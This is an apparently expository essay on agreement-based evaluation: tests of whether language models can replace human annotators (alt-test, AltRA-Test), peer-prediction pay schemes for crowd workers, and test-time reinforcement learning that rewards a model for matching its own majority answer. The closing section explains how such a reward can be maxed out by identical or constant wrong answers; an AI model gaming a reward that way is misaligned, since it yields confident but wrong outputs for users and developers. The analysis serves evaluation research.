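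As with balanced accuracy, a few rare items now get much of the weight, which makes the result less certain. By the formula that Calderon and colleagues use, the effective sample size here is 36 items instead of 100. It is even smaller if the rare items include only two or three of each rating. With only three people, the two who remain after one is left out can also disagree, which leaves the item without a majority class.

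### The SummEval case

Mistral-v3, a small open model, came close to giving a constant answer on SummEval, a dataset in which three experts rated computer-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It had the highest advantage probability of the six models (0.62), although its ratings correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings (0.12). GPT-4o's ratings had a higher correlation with the experts' (0.54) but a lower advantage probability (0.48).

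No model passed on the four aspects combined. When Calderon and colleagues tested each aspect separately, only Mistral-v3 passed on consistency, where the experts had given 89% of summaries a score of 5.

| Consistency ratings from | Share of 5s | Correlation with experts | Advantage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89% | | |
| Mistral-v3 | 97% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 | 58% | 0.52 | 0.68 |
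| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 39% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 18% | 0.59 | 0.32 |

The advantage probability rises almost consistently with the share of 5s a model gives, but the correlation doesn't, and the model with the most 5s has by far the lowest correlation. GPT-4o was much better at identifying which summaries the experts would mark down, but it often gave a 4 where they gave a 5, and each of those ratings lost it a point.

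Calderon and colleagues see the result partly as a strength of their method. Mistral-v3 was the only model whose ratings were as skewed as the experts', and they argue that the alt-test captures this kind of alignment while correlation misses it. Their argument holds if a project needs ratings on the experts' scale, for example to report an average score. But Mistral-v3 would be little help in finding the inconsistent summaries. As they acknowledge, a model that gave every summary a 5 would also pass on this aspect. Its accuracy against the majority vote would be 0.89.

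The weighted version would suit this aspect better, but it would need a large sample. In a set of 100 summaries with the same spread of majority ratings, only 11 would be rated below 5, and the effective sample size would be about 14.

A model can also learn the experts' scale and still tell summaries apart. When the prompt included four rated examples, GPT-4o-mini gave a 5 for consistency 84% of the time. In tests on small samples drawn from the whole dataset, the examples raised its advantage probability from 0.53 to 0.79 and its correlation from 0.49 to 0.60.

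### Where accuracy against the majority vote does help

The model and the left-out annotator can also tie because neither matches any of the other annotators. This is common when there are many labels and annotators often disagree.

In the WAX dataset, crowd workers read a short explanation of how two words are connected, such as "shark" and "sharp", and chose one of 16 types of relation. Suppose three workers choose "has property", "part of" and "function", and a model chooses "synonym". No matter which worker the test leaves out, that worker and the model both disagree with the other two workers, so both score zero. The test gives the model a point for the tie, even though no worker chose its answer.

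Mistral-v3 matched the majority vote on only 17% of WAX items, but its advantage probability was 0.50. A rough calculation suggests that most of that 0.50 came from ties in which neither the model nor the left-out worker matched any other worker. If each worker picks the intended relation 58% of the time and otherwise picks a label that nobody else chooses, two workers agree about a third of the time, as they did in WAX. With six such workers per item, a model that never matched anyone would still tie with the left-out worker on about 43% of items.

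Accuracy against the majority vote detects this kind of undeserved credit, because a model gets nothing for an answer that nobody else gave. It doesn't detect a model that always gives the same answer on SummEval, because there the model and the person tie when both match the majority, which also raises the model's accuracy.

Calderon and colleagues found the same effect of many labels in simulations. With more labels, a model needed more items to pass when the simulated people were reliable, but passed more easily when they were unreliable. When annotators are unreliable, the researchers advise using a smaller margin and reporting accuracy against the majority vote alongside the alt-test. They also argue that an easier pass is reasonable in this case, since another unreliable person would be no better. That is a fair argument for replacing one annotator with a model, but it doesn't make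 the resulting labels more useful.

### What counts as a high advantage probability

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with human annotators on a task with only two possible answers. Each of 288 people read ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. The model judged the same pairs. It had an advantage probability of 0.841 and agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time.

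Comparing the advantage probability of 0.841 with what other judges would have scored helps show whether it is as high as it sounds. With two options, a judge loses a comparison only when it takes the minority side and the left-out person takes the majority side. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 56% agreement between two people would mean that a typical person sided with the majority about 67% of the time.

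| Judge | Accuracy against the majority vote | Advantage probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (estimate) | 50% | 0.66 |
| Typical participant (estimate) | 67% | 0.78 |
| Language model (reported) | 72% | 0.84 |

The model was therefore somewhat better than a typical participant at predicting what the group would prefer. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that its judgments are well aligned with people's. That is reasonable for this topic as long as readers know how little the participants agreed, which the study reports as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. Each person judged only ten pairs, too few for the alt-test's person-by-person comparisons, which need at least 30 items for the *t*-test.

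### Comparing agreement with and without the model

Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, so annotators often have few items in common. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this situation in *ALTRA-TEST*. Three of them also devised the original alt-test. The new test needs at least three human labels per item, but the people who provide them can differ from item to item.

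AltRA-Test measures whether agreement falls when the model takes one person's place:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected coefficient, for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item, chosen at random, with the model's label. Calculate alpha again.
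4. Subtract the first alpha from the second, then add a margin equal to 10% of the human disagreement, which is one minus the first alpha.
5. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

The margin shrinks when people agree strongly and grows when they don't, so the project doesn't need to choose separate margins for experts and crowd workers.

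In the example with 100 summaries, the three experts agree on everything, so their alpha is 1. Replacing one expert with the model that always answers 5 doesn't change the ratings of the good summaries, but each of the ten bad ones now has ratings of 2, 2 and 5. Of the 300 pairs of ratings, 20 disagree, or 6.67%. The pooled ratings contain 280 fives and 20 twos, so chance alone would produce 12.49% disagreement. Alpha is 1 − 6.67/12.49, or about 0.47. The margin is zero because the experts never disagreed, so the model fails.

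When the experts agree perfectly, however, even a model that copied them exactly would fail this test, because its result would be zero and the rule requires more than zero. The three careful labellers give a fairer comparison. Their alpha is 0.31, and the test allows it to fall by about 0.07. Replacing one of them with the constant labeller lowers alpha to 0.11, so the constant labeller fails. Replacing one with a fourth careful labeller leaves alpha at 0.31 on average. The alt-test would usually have passed both the constant labeller and the fourth careful one.

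### How well AltRA-Test works

Omar and colleagues first checked AltRA-Test in simulations, where they knew the correct labels and could make the model more or less accurate than the human annotators. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98% of the better models passed and about 1% of the worse ones did. With 100 items, 88% of the better models passed. On tasks with two labels, only 82% of the better models passed, even with 200 items. At any given rate of wrongly accepting worse models, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better ones than the alt-test did.

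Another simulation used annotators who tended to make the same mistake on an item. When the models didn't share this tendency, 18% of the worse models passed the alt-test at a margin of 0.1, and 2% passed AltRA-Test. About 90% of the better models passed each test.

Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the human annotators. Replacing one of the three annotators who miss coded insults with a model that labels every comment correctly would lower alpha from 1 to 0.86, while a model that misses the same insults would leave it at 1.

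One dataset of photographs had known answers, so the researchers could check the test against them. People labelled these photographs correctly 94% of the time on average. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed the test. The other 36 were less accurate, and all of them failed.

The main experiment covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. The higher figure is probably slightly inflated, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. A project that tries several prompts should run the final test on new items.

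Whether a model passed depended heavily on the task. Every text model passed when assigning star ratings to a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed when judging the persuasiveness of arguments or the severity of hate speech. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model than without it.

### When the people hardly agree

If human annotators label almost at random, replacing one of them with a random labeller changes very little. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when the annotators' alpha was above 0.1. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. A model that always gave the most common label passed at most 32% of the time, and only when human agreement was near zero.

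Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when the human annotators' alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below this, mostly ones that ask people which of two generated images, videos or voices they prefer. The raters of the speech recordings in the SOMOS dataset had an alpha of only 0.05, and all seven audio models passed the test there with their best prompts. A model that passes in this case would do about as well as another person, but on a task where another person adds little information. The persuasion study by Bamberger and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.118, would also fall below the limit.

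If clearer guidelines raise agreement above the limit, the project can run the test again on the new labels.

### When the two tests disagree

Nine of the 20 datasets had enough overlap between annotators for both tests. With a margin of 0.1 for the alt-test, the two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. 44 models passed AltRA-Test and 42 passed the alt-test, but they were often different models. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test.

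The results were reversed on SummEval, where six of 11 models passed the alt-test and only two passed AltRA-Test. Qwen3-8B beat all three experts on the alt-test, but replacing an expert with it lowered alpha from 0.60 to at most 0.51. The alt-test counts only whether the model or the expert was closer to the other experts' ratings on each summary, whereas alpha also depends on how far apart the ratings were and how much agreement to expect by chance. Either difference could explain the result. The summaries had no known correct ratings, so Omar and colleagues don't say which test was right.

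When the tests disagree about a task with a rare class, the model's recall on control items from that class can help determine whether it can replace a human annotator.

### Testing separate groups of people

A model can pass the test by agreeing with the largest group of annotators while ignoring a smaller one. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups that gave different answers to the same items. Models that followed the larger group usually passed. When that group supplied most of the labels, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer mistakes than people did by the smaller group's standards.

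If a project needs the model to reflect each group's views, it can run AltRA-Test separately within each group. In a dataset where 123 people had judged whether chatbot conversations were safe, four models passed when everyone's labels were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one of these also failed in two other groups.

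Those failures were narrow, and running 13 tests makes it more likely that a model will fail at least one by chance. The failures are a reason to collect more labels from the groups concerned before concluding that the model misrepresents those groups.

A project that studies annotator disagreement may also want to reject a model that makes the labels too consistent. In the equivalence version of AltRA-Test, a model passes only if alpha neither falls nor rises by more than the margin. This version needs far more data. Even with a slightly wider margin, a simulated model exactly as accurate as the human annotators passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

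## Paying or ranking annotators by agreement

Unlike a language model that might replace them, annotators gain from matching one another if their pay or access to work depends on it.

### Matching rules on two marketplaces

Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that the Brexit project used, had a built-in rule of this kind called SimplePlurality. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *HIT Review Policies* describes how it worked in a version of the software that Amazon retired in 2019. Several workers answered the same questions, and an answer counted as agreed if enough of them gave it. Each worker's score was the share of questions on which they gave the agreed answer, counting only questions that had one. The requester, who posted the work, could set the software to approve workers above one score and reject those below another.

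In Amazon's example, three workers answer four questions about a piece of clothing. All three answer "large", two answer "coat", and a different two answer "blue". Their answers to the fourth question, "Furry", "fur" and "furr", don't match, so the software ignores it. One worker scores 100% and the other two score 66%. A requester who rejected workers scoring below 70% would reject both of them over one answer each.

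Suppose each job contains ten comments from the running example, and the requester rejects anyone who matches the majority vote on fewer than eight. A careful labeller working with two others would have about 6.5% of their jobs rejected. A constant labeller working with two careful ones would have about 3.2% rejected.

SimplePlurality is now history. The marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

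Toloka's *Majority vote*, a help page last updated in July 2023, describes a similar rule on another marketplace. A requester could use a worker's rate of agreement to set their skill score, which controlled access to other work. The requester could also use it to suspend or ban the worker, or to accept everything they had submitted. One example bans workers who match the majority on less than 65% of their recent answers. The constant labeller, who matches about nine times in ten, would usually avoid this ban.

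Toloka advised against the rule for tasks with many possible answers, for tasks that required workers to transcribe text, upload files or select objects in a photo, and for questions with no right answer, such as which design they preferred. In its best example, workers either choose at least three of twenty categories for an image or report that the image did not load. Workers rarely choose exactly the same categories, so most tasks with a majority answer are ones that everybody marked "Not displayed". Some of those images may have failed to load, but workers who rushed through the tasks would also have given matching answers.

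Toloka also told requesters not to require unanimity. If they did, the rule would count only tasks on which everyone agreed, so every worker would score 100%.

The old rule is probably no longer in use, at least in this form. According to Toloka's 2024 *Market opportunity and competitive strengths*, the company planned to close its crowdsourcing platform at the end of that year. Its newer platform still supports majority voting among people who check the same task, but the announcement doesn't mention any link to pay or bans. A language model now checks every item, and Toloka tells clients that they pay only for work that passes.

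### Why honest labelling loses

The simplest payment rule of this kind is *output agreement*, which pays a worker a fixed sum whenever their label matches another worker's for the same item. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same image and scored if they described it with the same word. Lehmann calls such games "disguised guessing games". A player who recognised an Iberian lynx, for example, would do better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

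In the running example, two careful labellers who report what they think agree on 80.6% of comments. Their agreement rises to 83.0% if one of them answers "acceptable" every time, and to 100% if both do.

Economists call a set of strategies an *equilibrium* if nobody can earn more by changing only their own. Honest labelling is not an equilibrium here:

1. A careful labeller thinks that 17% of comments are violating.
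2. Two careful labellers both think so on 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.3% of comments.
3. When one of them thinks a comment is violating, the probability that the other flags it is therefore 0.073 / 0.17 = 0.43.
4. Flagging the comment earns the payment 43% of the time, and marking it acceptable earns it 57% of the time.

Always answering "acceptable" is an equilibrium, because an annotator who flags a comment can't match a peer who never flags any. Economists call this an *uninformative* equilibrium, since the labels carry no information about the comments.

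Reading the comment raises the worker's estimate of the probability that the peer will flag it from 17% to 43%, which is still less than half. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) make the general point in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that rewarding agreement isn't enough when people can still expect to be in the minority after seeing the evidence.

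With these labellers, honesty is an equilibrium when at least one comment in seven is violating. At a prevalence of 20%, two honest workers match on 79.2% of comments. If one of them switches to labelling every comment "acceptable", they match on only 76.0%, but if both switch, they match on 100%.

### How the threshold drifts

Annotators usually know more about a comment than their label shows. For example, the careful labeller's 60 flags for blatant abuse were mostly right, and the 110 for veiled insults were mostly wrong. If a second careful labeller's mistakes don't depend on how blatant the comments looked to the first, the second would flag 74% of the comments the first flagged for blatant abuse and 26% of those flagged for veiled insults. Output agreement therefore rewards the first labeller for not flagging the comments that looked like veiled insults.

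If the second labeller does the same, a flag for blatant abuse matches only about half the time. The least blatant of those 60 comments are then no longer worth flagging either.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* analyses this process with a model in which each worker sees a number and reports "high" if it exceeds an announced threshold. The numbers average zero and combine a shared part with independent noise. If the threshold is 0.1, a worker who sees 0.11 should report "high", but expects a peer to report "high" only 48% of the time, and so reports "low". Once workers just above the threshold switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, which gives workers just above that level a reason to switch too. Eventually everyone reports "low". A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the same drift.

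### Payments that favour honesty if others are honest

*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, changes the payments so that honesty is the best response to honest peers. It treats each label as a prediction about the peer's label and pays more for better predictions. In the running example, "violating" counts as a 43% prediction that the peer will flag the comment, and "acceptable" counts as a 12% prediction. If the payment is one minus the squared error, the points are:

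| Worker's label | Peer says "violating" | Peer says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Acceptable | 0.22 | 0.99 |

A worker who thinks a comment is violating now expects 0.75 points for flagging it and 0.66 for clearing it. Two honest workers average 0.87 points, and a worker who always answers "acceptable" averages 0.86 when paired with an honest one. But two workers who always answer "acceptable" get 0.99. The project also has to know the prevalence of violating comments and the workers' error rates to set the payments.

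### The trick-or-treat experiment

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people find the uninformative answers that pay better. They told workers on Mechanical Turk a story about children at Halloween. The children visit one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. One house gives out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy from the chosen house. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays each child according to everyone's claims.

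The workers were all in the United States, could take part only once, and had to pass a quiz on the rules. They played 20 or 30 rounds with the same group. They couldn't talk, but could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each earned $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. 1,988 people played 861 games, and the researchers analysed 824 of them.

The first two payment rules rewarded players for matching one other player. The second, plain output agreement, paid $1.50 for a match and $0.10 otherwise. The third and fourth based pay on everyone's claims, to make it unstable or badly paid for all players to claim the same thing. In the fifth condition, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round.

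| Rule | Players per game | Honest play pays | Identical claims pay | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, with M&M's paying most | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on "M&M's" | 5% or fewer |
| Matching, with both candies paying the same | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Identical claims unstable | 4 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split, 11% on near-random claims | None |
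| Identical claims badly paid | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on "M&M's" | None |

A game counted as honest only if every player was honest, so flat pay is easier to compare with the other rules by looking at individual players. Two-thirds of the people on flat pay reported their candy honestly throughout, compared with about 15%, 20% and 16% under the first, third and fourth rules, respectively.

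The second rule favored honesty more than the running example does. Someone who received either candy could expect a peer to have the same one more than half the time, so honest play was an equilibrium. Players still moved away from honest play, mostly towards reporting gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55%). Some said in the exit survey that they had chosen gummy bears for that reason.

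The third rule removed the easy collusion, but players didn't go back to answering honestly. More than half used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out which strategy paid best.

### How far the result carries over

The experiment is good evidence that people will coordinate on empty answers when the payments are clear and they can watch the others, but weaker evidence for flat pay in annotation. Players couldn't avoid seeing their candy, so answering honestly took no effort, whereas a moderator has to read the comment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that peer prediction may work better where answering honestly takes more effort than answering strategically. The flat-pay group also played alone, so payment wasn't the only difference between the groups.

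The instructions may have mattered too. The story made clear that players could claim either candy, and Kong and colleagues point out that nobody told players honest play was an equilibrium. A real project would ask for honest answers. It could also keep workers from seeing one another's labels and give them new partners for every item.

Uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem in a 2014 study by Faltings and others, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites. That study's task had many possible answers, which makes it harder for strangers to settle on the same one. Most moderation tasks have few labels, and the most common one is an obvious choice for annotators trying to match each other.

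### Subtracting matches between different comments

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a repair in 2013 that uses the workers' labels on several items. In the account by Shnayder and colleagues, it works as follows for two workers:

1. Choose a comment that both have labelled, and award a point if their labels match.
2. Choose one other comment from each worker, making sure the two comments are different.
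3. Deduct a point if the labels on those two comments match.

Workers don't know which comments will serve which purpose. The deduction measures how often two workers would match just because both use one label often.

Two constant labellers always match, whether they label the same comment or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two careful labellers match 80.6% of the time on the same comment and 0.17² + 0.83² = 71.8% of the time on different comments, so they score 0.806 − 0.718 = 0.088. A constant labeller and a careful one match 83% of the time in both cases, so they score 0.83 − 0.83 = 0.

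The method rewards a label when the peer is more likely than usual to have given it. If a worker thinks a comment is violating, the peer has a 43% chance of flagging it, compared with 17% for comments in general. Flagging it therefore earns 0.26 points on average, and clearing it loses 0.26. Unlike output agreement, the method doesn't require a worker to expect to be in the majority.

With two labels, Dasgupta and Ghosh's method pays workers the most for honest labeling, although two workers who both swap the labels on every comment earn the same. A few control items would expose the swap. The method assumes that the comments are similar and independent, and that workers treat them all the same way. This assumption fails when a batch mixes comments from a quiet gardening forum and an angry political one, because workers could clear everything from the first and flag everything from the second.

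### More than two labels

With a rating scale, the simple method can fail because neighbouring ratings are correlated. A student who would give an essay 4 out of 5 may think other students are more likely than usual to give it a 5. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online learning platform did not meet the condition the simple method requires.

Their *correlated agreement* method therefore replaces exact matching. It counts two labels as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would produce, and subtracts such agreements between different items. Under its assumptions, no strategy earns a worker more than honest reporting, and answering without looking at the items always earns less. However, the method does not reward workers for every distinction they make. For example, if 4 and 5 count as agreeing with exactly the same ratings, a worker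 who reports every 4 as a 5 earns just as much.

The project has to know which labels go together, though it can estimate this from the workers' own labels if there are enough items.

### Paying more for rare matches

The *Peer Truth Serum* pays more for a match on a rarer label. The project publishes the share of past reports that used each label and divides the payment for a match by that share. If 17% of past labels are "violating", a match on "violating" pays 1 / 0.17 = 5.9 points and a match on "acceptable" pays 1 / 0.83 = 1.2 points.

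Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, distinguish two assumptions about workers' beliefs. Output agreement works if each worker thinks their own observation is the one a peer is most likely to share. The serum needs only that observing a label raises the worker's estimate of its probability by a larger proportion than that of any other label. For example, a customer who dislikes a very popular product can still expect most people to like it, while thinking complaints more likely than before.

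The running example meets only the second condition. When the worker sees a violation, the probability of a matching flag rises to 2.5 times its usual value, while that of a matching "acceptable" falls to 0.7 times. The expected payment for each answer equals its ratio, so the worker earns more on average by flagging the comment.

The serum assumes that workers start with the same beliefs, report only once and don't collude. Two workers who agreed to flag every comment would earn 5.9 points per comment until the published shares reflected their flags. Shnayder and colleagues describe a later version by Radanovic and others in which the equilibrium where everyone reports honestly pays the most, if the population is large enough to estimate how often people use each label.

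### Agreeing on something irrelevant

Workers can beat all these methods by basing their labels on something that varies between comments and is easier to check than the rule. Suppose two workers flag every comment with an odd number of characters. Their labels always match on the same comment but only half the time on different comments, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's method pays them 0.5 points, nearly six times what honest work earns.

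The table gives the average points per comment for each method. The last column assumes that the published shares reflect the workers' behaviour and that, when a constant labeller is paired with a careful one, most of the other workers are careful.

| Pair of workers | Output agreement | Peer prediction | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Peer Truth Serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.088 | 1.31 |
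| One constant, one careful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0 | 1 |
| Both constant | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Both flag odd lengths | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 2 |

Strangers are unlikely to settle on odd lengths without talking, but they can take the same shortcut without planning to. Workers in a hurry might all flag comments that contain swearing. If 10% of comments do, they would score 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18 points under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, about twice the score for careful work. Their labels would carry information about swearing rather than about the website's rules.

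Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to a 2016 paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who suggest checking a random sample of the reports against known answers.

### The project can't choose the threshold

For two labels and independent mistakes, the average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method is 2*p*(1 − *p*) × J₁ × J₂, where *p* is the prevalence and J₁ and J₂ are the two labellers' values of Youden's J. At a prevalence of 0.1, two careful labellers who each have a J of 0.7 receive an average of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.088. The constant labeller has a J of zero, so their average payment is zero.

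Paying annotators by J also encourages the over-flagging that balanced accuracy rewards. The earlier annotator who also flagged 100 doubtful comments has a J of 0.72 and would earn 0.091 points when paired with a careful peer. The annotator would be paid for those extra flags even if the guidelines ruled them out.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* reaches a similar conclusion from its model of workers who see a number. Under some conditions, Dasgupta and Ghosh's method stops workers from drifting towards a constant answer. But in many cases, workers settle on a single threshold that depends on the information they have, and the project can't change it. The paper proposes asking workers for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, scoring it with correlated agreement and converting it to two labels afterwards. This gives the project more thresholds to choose from, at least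 in the model's standard case.

### Small stakes

Few of these payments compensate workers for the time they spend reading. Suppose that reading a comment takes nine seconds longer than clicking "acceptable", as in the earlier example, and that a worker wants $15 an hour for that time, or 3.75 cents per comment. Careful work earns only 0.088 points more per comment than a constant answer, so each point would have to be worth about 43 cents. If 1% of comments were violating, each point would have to be worth nearly $4.

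The average payment would still be only 3.75 cents per comment, but a worker could gain or lose a full point on a single comment. Over 100 comments, a careful labeller would score 8.8 points in total on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 if the scores are independent. About 7% of careful labellers would finish below zero by chance. The project can reduce this noise by comparing each label with those of many peers.

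In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) used correlated agreement to pay people for forecasts, averaging each score over 100 peers. The 891 Mechanical Turk workers could update their forecasts on 18 questions for a week and earned an average of four cents per question per day. Some were paid daily based on agreement, while others were paid at the end for accuracy.

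The daily payments brought people back more often and led to more updates, but the forecasts were no better. The average final score was 0.720 for the agreement group and 0.725 for the accuracy group, a difference that was not significant. On this scale, answering "50%" to every question would score 0.75. Under some methods of combining each group's forecasts, the agreement group did significantly worse on easy questions.

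A third group received accuracy payments and a daily ranking by agreement, with no money attached to the rank. Its average score was 0.726. Among the most active workers, those who saw rankings made more updates than those who didn't, but the group as a whole returned to the site less often. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that ranking annotators by agreement would improve their labels.

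### Do workers understand the payments?

An incentive can't work as designed if workers don't know what it rewards. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for paying people whose answers nobody can check, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He argues that the evidence is thin and mostly weak, largely because the methods are too complicated to explain.

He reports better results for versions of the Peer Truth Serum, which slightly but significantly improved peer grading in a real class and online workers' answers to questions about themselves. The researchers in both studies explained its basic features, but it isn't clear whether participants understood how the payments worked.

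In the test most relevant to annotation, participants had to work for their information. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked them which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one. Participants could draw marbles as evidence, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. Some earned flat pay, some bet on other people's answers, and some bet on the correct box. Those betting on others' answers did more extra tasks than those on flat pay, but fewer than those betting on the correct box. Their answers also became more accurate with effort. This supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that peer-based pay may work better when honest answers take effort.

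Some researchers skip the explanation and just tell people that honest answers will earn them the most. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when no donation would take place, while people making real donations gave 44%. A third group, who also made no real donation but had been told that honesty paid best, said 47%. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. But what people are told may be false, since honesty pays best only if others are honest too. Workers who find that out may stop trusting the instructions.

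### Paying on control items

If the correct answers to some items are known, a project can base each worker's pay on those items alone and ignore what other workers say. As long as workers can't recognise these control items, honest work is worthwhile whatever the others do, and workers gain nothing by coordinating on a constant answer or on a rule such as whether an item has an odd number of characters.

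Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* recommended that control items make up at least 1% of the work, or ten comments in the running example. If those ten had the same mix of classes as the full set, the constant labeller would get nine of them right.

The project could instead use 32 control items, 16 from each class, adding a point for every right answer and deducting one for every wrong answer. The constant labeller would average zero, and the careful labeller would average 22.4 points with a standard deviation of 4. These scores would separate the two slightly more clearly than Dasgupta and Ghosh's method would on all 1,000 comments with one peer for each. The extra reading time on 1,000 comments is worth $37.50, so the project would have to pay about $1.67 per point to cover it.

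The project can also choose what it pays for, by deducting more for false alarms if it wants fewer of them, or including more veiled insults if annotators are missing those. If pay doesn't depend on agreement, annotators will have less reason to hide their disagreements, and the project can still use low agreement to choose comments for an expert to read.

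## Training a model on its own majority answer

Developers can also reward a language model for matching the majority vote among its own answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

The reward usually comes from comparing the model's answer with a known one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, dropped the known answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

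1. Sample many answers to the same question (64 in the main experiments).
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, which stands in for the correct one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model, then repeat with new samples from the adjusted model.

The correct answer to "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?" is 40. It is easy to get 30 instead by subtracting the 50 even numbers and the 20 multiples of 5 without adding back the 10 numbers that are in both groups.

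| Eight sampled answers | Pseudo-label | Rewarded answers | Rewards that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40, 30, 30, 50, 60 | 40 | The four 40s | 8 of 8 |
| 30, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 30 | The three 30s | 3 of 8 |

The training program subtracts the question's average reward from each answer's reward. In the first row the average is 0.5, so each 40 counts as +0.5 and every other answer as −0.5. In the second row the average is 0.375. Each 30 counts as +0.625 and each 40 as −0.375, so the model becomes more likely to make the slip and less likely to give the correct answer.

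### What TTRL gained

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from four benchmarks, without the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. Three of the benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and the fourth, GPQA, contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
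|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The models did more than learn to repeat their original majority answers. On AMC, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of its majority vote before training. The pseudo-labels can improve along with the model because each round uses a new vote.

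Training helped even where most pseudo-labels were wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong pseudo-label produces wrong rewards only for answers that match it and for correct answers. Other wrong answers still correctly receive zero, and this model's wrong answers were so widely scattered that most did not match the pseudo-label.

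The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because a constant labeller would have been nearly as accurate. Only about 13% of the untrained model's answers were correct, so giving every answer a zero would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

Lucky hits also depend on having many possible answers. With only two labels, a wrong pseudo-label makes every reward wrong, because the model is rewarded for the wrong answer and not for the correct one. Having few possible answers may be one reason the gains on GPQA were small, although the models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge.

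### Identical answers earn full reward

The average reward for a question equals the majority share, which is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. It reaches 1 when all the answers are identical, whether they are all 40, 30 or 0. Every reward then equals the average, so training on that question no longer changes the model and can't correct a wrong answer.

A model rewarded for matching its own majority answer earns the same reward for answering every question correctly as for answering "0" to everything. Similarly, paid workers who all answer "acceptable" agree fully with the majority, whether or not that answer is right.

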